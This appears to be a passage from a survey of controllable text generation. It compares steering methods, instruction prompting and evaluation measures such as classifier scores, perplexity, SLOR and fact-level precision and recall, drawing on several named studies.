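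Some style is part of the meaning. A complaint that calls a kettle "the wretched thing" shows the shop how angry the customer is, which may affect how the shop replies. Hua and Wang treated this kind of dependence as normal and designed their planner to predict each sentence's style from its content. If a tone conveys an attitude, no method can remove the tone without losing some of the meaning.

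Wibisono and Wang respond by letting the user define content for each task, so sentiment can be style in one task and content in another. A lecturer rewriting a course description, for example, has to keep the subject and the prerequisites but may change anything else. The definition gives the system a specific list of things to preserve, but it doesn't make the separation easier to learn, as the headlines showed.

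For many tasks, keeping most of the content may be enough. In *AraDetox* (2026), language models rewrote social-media posts to remove offensive language, and three native Arabic speakers judged that the rewrites largely kept the original claims, targets and stances.

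## Measuring control, and the comparison with plain instructions

Most studies of controlled generation evaluate methods with attribute classifiers, perplexity, counts of distinct word sequences, and human ratings. Each has faults that can change which method seems best, and none measures whether a text still has the content the user wanted.

### What the usual measures miss

Control effectiveness usually means the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the requested attribute, so the score depends on the classifier. Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers for each attribute. For sentiment control, GeDi scored 95.0% with DistilBERT and 97.6% with T5, but only 81.0% with DeBERTa. GeDi's scores were nearly perfect for negative text and lower for positive text. When Lorandi and Belz tested DeBERTa on Yelp reviews with known labels, it missed 27% of the reviews it should have identified,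 so it may also have counted some of GeDi's successful outputs as failures.

Even with several classifiers, the ranking depends on how their results are combined. If their scores are averaged, the best system for sentiment is Prior CTG, which learns a latent space of attributes and uses it to steer GPT-2, with 92.6% to GeDi's 91.2%. By majority vote, GeDi leads with 97.4% to 92.4%.

Another problem is that researchers often train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and then apply it to continuations of news or chat, where it may be less accurate (Ashok and Póczos, 2024, *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*).

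Perplexity penalises rare words, as in the earlier example of "agreeable" and "good". Lorandi and Belz therefore also used SLOR, which compares a text's probability with the probabilities of its words out of context:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\log p(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i)\Big)$$

A rare word lowers both terms, so it barely reduces the score if it suits its context. The gap between two systems can look very different on the two measures. Falcon 40B, a chat model from 2023, had an average perplexity of 4,326 when given instructions and examples, compared with 17 for BOLT, but their SLOR scores were much closer, at 11.6 and 13.2.

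Averaging may explain part of that gap. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one garbled text has a perplexity of 200,000, the average is about 2,020. SLOR uses logarithms, so one bad text has much less effect.

However, SLOR doesn't penalise repetition. In the topic test, CTRL had the lowest perplexity and the highest SLOR of any system, but only 4.2% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 61.9% for GeDi.

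Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. It falls as texts get longer or more numerous, because common phrases recur. Lorandi and Belz kept each system's published settings, which limited DExperts to 20 tokens and CTRL to 256, so part of CTRL's low score comes from length. In a test of including given keywords, 40.5% of BOLT's words were distinct, while no other system exceeded 10.9%. But BOLT was so slow that its score is based on only 35 prompts, while the others' scores are based on 7,231.

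People notice faults that these formulas miss. For example, raters found text less fluent when PPLM steered it for sentiment, though perplexity didn't show the drop. But ratings are expensive, so samples are small. Ashok and Póczos had three crowd workers rate each text from 1 to 10, using 50 prompts for most tasks. For avoiding toxicity, average scores ranged from 6.2 for an unsteered model to 7.9 for a human writer, so the ranking depends on small differences.

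Language models are cheaper judges, but style can bias their judgements. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers rewrote research ideas in different styles while trying to keep the science the same. The judges recognised the intended styles, largely in agreement with people, but as the title indicates, style affected their evaluations of the ideas more than substance did. A model that scores style reliably may therefore judge content poorly.

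### Instructions as a method of control

Most users now control a language model by telling it what to write. Developers make this possible through instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable replies. They often also train it on people's preferences between replies.

An instruction $i$ works much like a control code, because the model writes from $p(x \mid i)$ and needs no separate classifier. But users can write instructions in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of codes. They can also specify the content and style together, as in "Tell the shop politely that the kettle died after two days, and add no other facts." Conditioning on $i$ doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. It has learned to follow such requests from examples, and may still associate a polite tone with milder complaints.

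Researchers call an instruction without examples zero-shot and one with a few worked examples few-shot.

### Twelve systems on the same data

Lorandi and Belz wanted to compare methods under equal conditions. They found 44 suitable papers in a large archive of language research, but only 10 had both code and trained models available. They dropped two whose topics didn't match and added four other systems, for a total of 12. They ran these on prompts from four collections, with three random seeds. Two of the systems were chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, controlled only by instructions.

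The table gives the average of the three classifiers for the main systems, with zero-shot results for the chat models. Guessing would score 50% for sentiment and 25% for topic.

| System | Right sentiment | Right topic | Memory | Seconds per sentiment text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 6.6 GB | 0.35 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 9.4 GB | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, instructed | 90.7% | 55.6% | 137.9 GB | 1.9 |
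| Falcon 40B, instructed | 79.8% | 45.9% | 83.6 GB | 1.4 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 1.5 GB | 37.4 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | | 3.7 GB | 22.8 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | | 9.2 GB | 0.19 |
| CTRL | | 40.6% | 14.4 GB | |

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods consistently outperform general chat models. That is too strong for sentiment, where Llama 2 beat four of the seven specialised systems and came within two points of the best. For topic, the gap between Llama 2 and the leaders is large, but the test favoured some systems:

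- **PPLM** had no lists for sport, business or world news, so they mapped only science and technology onto its topics. This was the easiest topic for every system.
- **CTRL** had no code for world news. They used `Fitness` for sport, and `Finance` and `Legal` for business.
- **The chat models** received only a short label, as in "with a World topic". All three classifiers had learned the topics from a collection of news stories, where "World" means international news. GeDi had learned the same four news categories, but a chat model had to guess what the label meant.

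Adding examples to the instructions made Llama 2 worse, lowering its sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1%. Poor examples may be the reason. One sentence given as an example of negative text states that a test article is a quarter of the size of the sail a company plans to fly in 2016, which isn't negative.

The systems' time and memory use are also only roughly comparable, because Lorandi and Belz timed PPLM and the chat models on different processors, and the systems wrote texts of different lengths. Still, PPLM needs little memory but a lot of time, while a large chat model needs a lot of memory but little time. Prior CTG needs little of either, but a developer has to train it for each set of attributes.

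### How far the new scores differ from the old

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with published ones on the same prompts. The correlation was only 0.31. Five of their scores were lower than the published ones, and three were higher.

| System and attribute | Published score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
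| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The DExperts result looks like an error in the re-run. Lorandi and Belz list its steering strength $\alpha$ as 0.0. With that setting, the expert and anti-expert have no effect, so the output would not depend on the requested sentiment and would match it about half the time, as it did.

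Excluding DExperts raises the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.74 for the other seven results. The published scores are therefore a better guide than the lower figure implies, but differences of 8 to 27 points are common enough to change how the systems rank.

### Two attributes, and a list of keywords

Researchers often measure control of two attributes by averaging the separate scores. This overstates success, because a text can have the right sentiment but the wrong topic. Lorandi and Belz also counted the texts in which both were correct. The figures below use a majority vote of the classifiers.

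| System | Sentiment: requested alone, with topic | Topic: requested alone, with sentiment | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | 92.4%, 85.5% | 82.7%, 64.9% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 73.2%, 59.7% | 65.3%, 86.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 89.1%, 87.6% | 56.0%, 55.7% | 48.4% |

Prior CTG ranks first on these figures, although the paper's discussion describes PPLM as the leader. Llama 2's score on each attribute barely fell when the other was added, while Prior CTG's topic score fell 18 points. PPLM's topic score rose, possibly because its two-attribute settings used larger steps.

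A fourth system, Multi CTG, got both sentiment and topic right in 12.5% of texts. Guessing among two sentiments and four topics would give the same rate, so this re-run may also have had a fault.

The keyword test came closest to measuring control over content. Each text had to include four given words, such as "court", "culture", "communism" and "capitalism". C BART, which is built to insert and replace words around required ones, included all four every time. Llama 2 did so in 27.6% of texts and Falcon in 28.8%. Instructions worked well for setting the tone of these two models' texts but did not reliably make them include particular words.

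### When people judged the results

Ashok and Póczos made a different comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested instructions and steering on the same instruction-tuned model, Mistral 7B, and asked people to judge how well each text met the request. The steering methods included FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding and NeuroLogic, which scores each candidate word by generating the most likely continuation and checking it. The first author wrote the human texts.

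| Task | Zero-shot instruction | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Human writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding toxicity | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive sentiment | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| World news | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensational news | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Exciting story | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

DExperts scored between 6.84 and 7.39 on these tasks, though for toxicity and sentiment it steered a version of Mistral without instruction tuning. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but the instruction outscored all four steering methods on every task. The human score is only a rough guide because it comes from one person.

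Instructions did worse when the request involved counting. Mistral wrote exactly five words 12% of the time when asked to, and never wrote exactly two verbs. It wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time, while NeuroLogic always did.

The two comparisons overlap less than their conclusions suggest, which explains much of the disagreement:

- **Models.** Lorandi and Belz compared a chat model with methods that mostly steered GPT-2, whereas Ashok and Póczos applied both approaches to an instruction-tuned model. A method designed for GPT-2 may add little to a model that already follows requests.
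- **Methods.** DExperts is the only steering method in both studies, and its re-run was probably faulty. Ashok and Póczos didn't test Prior CTG or GeDi, the leaders in the other study.
- **Judges.** A classifier checks whether a text resembles its training category. A person can recognise world news that looks unlike those examples.
- **Tasks.** Ashok and Póczos tested one topic, "World News", which is a clearer request than "World".

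Ashok and Póczos's comparison is closer to the choice facing someone who already has an instruction-tuned model, and instructions do better in it. Lorandi and Belz show that a small specialised system can still control a fixed set of attributes using a fraction of the memory.

### Instructions against steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with steering vectors on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts for each setting. For each concept, a language model wrote a suitable prompt, while the steering methods changed Gemma's activations. A language-model judge then gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, addressing the user's instruction and fluency.

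The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Here $c$, $r$ and $f$ are the scores for the concept, the instruction and fluency. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and any zero makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning the concept and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
| --- | --- |
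| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a trained adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.543 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The average difference is the simplest steering vector. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature supplies a direction for steering. With every method, stronger steering lowered the score for addressing the instruction.

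Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the average-difference vector's score stayed at about 0.24. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the result suggests that the advantage of instructions could be greater today.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a list of autoencoder features, many of them tied to particular words. Their example, the Golden Gate Bridge, is content rather than style. Vectors may do better with broad styles. Xu and Sheng's edit came within four points of a system prompt.

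*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts Wu and colleagues. It used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder features, which brought their performance close to LoRA's. This shows that the original feature selection was poor, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

Better instructions don't necessarily prevent unwanted changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on requests to change attributes such as reading difficulty and formality. It measured whether a model changed the requested attribute by the right amount and whether it also changed other attributes. Side effects were severe in every model. More detailed instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and explicit warnings about what to avoid helped only slightly.

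All these comparisons used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A test that checks the content

Neither Lorandi and Belz nor Ashok and Póczos measured whether a change of style preserved the content. In most of their tasks, a system could continue a short opening with any content. For example, a cheerful text about a holiday that began with "The kettle" could get full marks for sentiment and fluency.

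A better test would start with a fixed list of facts and ask for them in several styles. A checker would then list the claims in each text and compare them with the originals. With $C$ for the original claims and $C'$ for those in the text, the two basic measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that the text expresses}}{|C|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C' \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|C'|}$$

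Suppose a complaint contains four facts: the kettle is poor, it died after two days, it cost £30, and the customer wants a refund. A cheerful version leaves out the poor quality and adds that delivery was quick and the staff were kind. It keeps three of the four facts, so its recall is 75%. The complaint supports three of its five claims, so its precision is 60%. A separate score would measure whether the text was cheerful. Comparing these figures across styles would show which styles cause the model to omit or invent facts.

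He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, built the part of such a test that checks the facts. They gave models lists of claims and asked for biographies or answers that included every claim and no others. They combined precision and recall into $F_1$, which is high only when both are:

| Model | Average $F_1$ | Texts with no omissions or additions |
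| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for this task | 91.0% | 28.0% |

Many texts can contain errors even when the average score is high. If a model handles each of 20 claims correctly 95% of the time, independently, only 36% of its texts will be perfect. Claude's average was low mainly because it scored 1.0% on one task, where the claims attributed one famous person's life to another and it refused to write false statements. Training on the task raised the small Llama model to GPT-4o's level, so developers can train a model to follow a list of facts.

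The style score is essential too. He and colleagues tested a program that simply joined the claims together. It preserved the content perfectly but scored only 2.01 out of 5 for following instructions.

Claims are also harder to check in some styles. He and colleagues note that metaphors can't be verified in the same way as plain statements, so a checker might wrongly mark a poetic version as incomplete. *Focus On Facts* (2026) proposes text embeddings that ignore style and respond to facts, which could allow a check that needs less computation.

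*EDITORS Know Your Style!* scored both style and content in its author-imitation experiments. But the requested content was a short description, such as a story of adventure and survival, rather than a list of facts, so a model could match that description and still invent details.

Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026) kept the facts fixed and varied the style in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI*. They divided 600 invented customer complaints equally among six Llama models, and each model replied to its 100 complaints in both an empathetic and a formal tone. Before steering, a program replaced details such as names and order numbers with placeholders. Afterwards, it restored the real values wherever the model had kept the placeholder.

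The replies contained 1.2% to 3.7% of the recorded details, depending on the model. With about 7.5 details per complaint, that is roughly one detail in every seven replies. The measure is harsh because it counts only exact matches and includes labels, such as the customer's mood, that a reply has no reason to repeat. In a separate test of 100 complaints, empathetic replies contained 0.56% of the details when placeholders were used and none otherwise. Shrivastava and colleagues report no unsteered replies, so the models might have left out most of the details even without steering.
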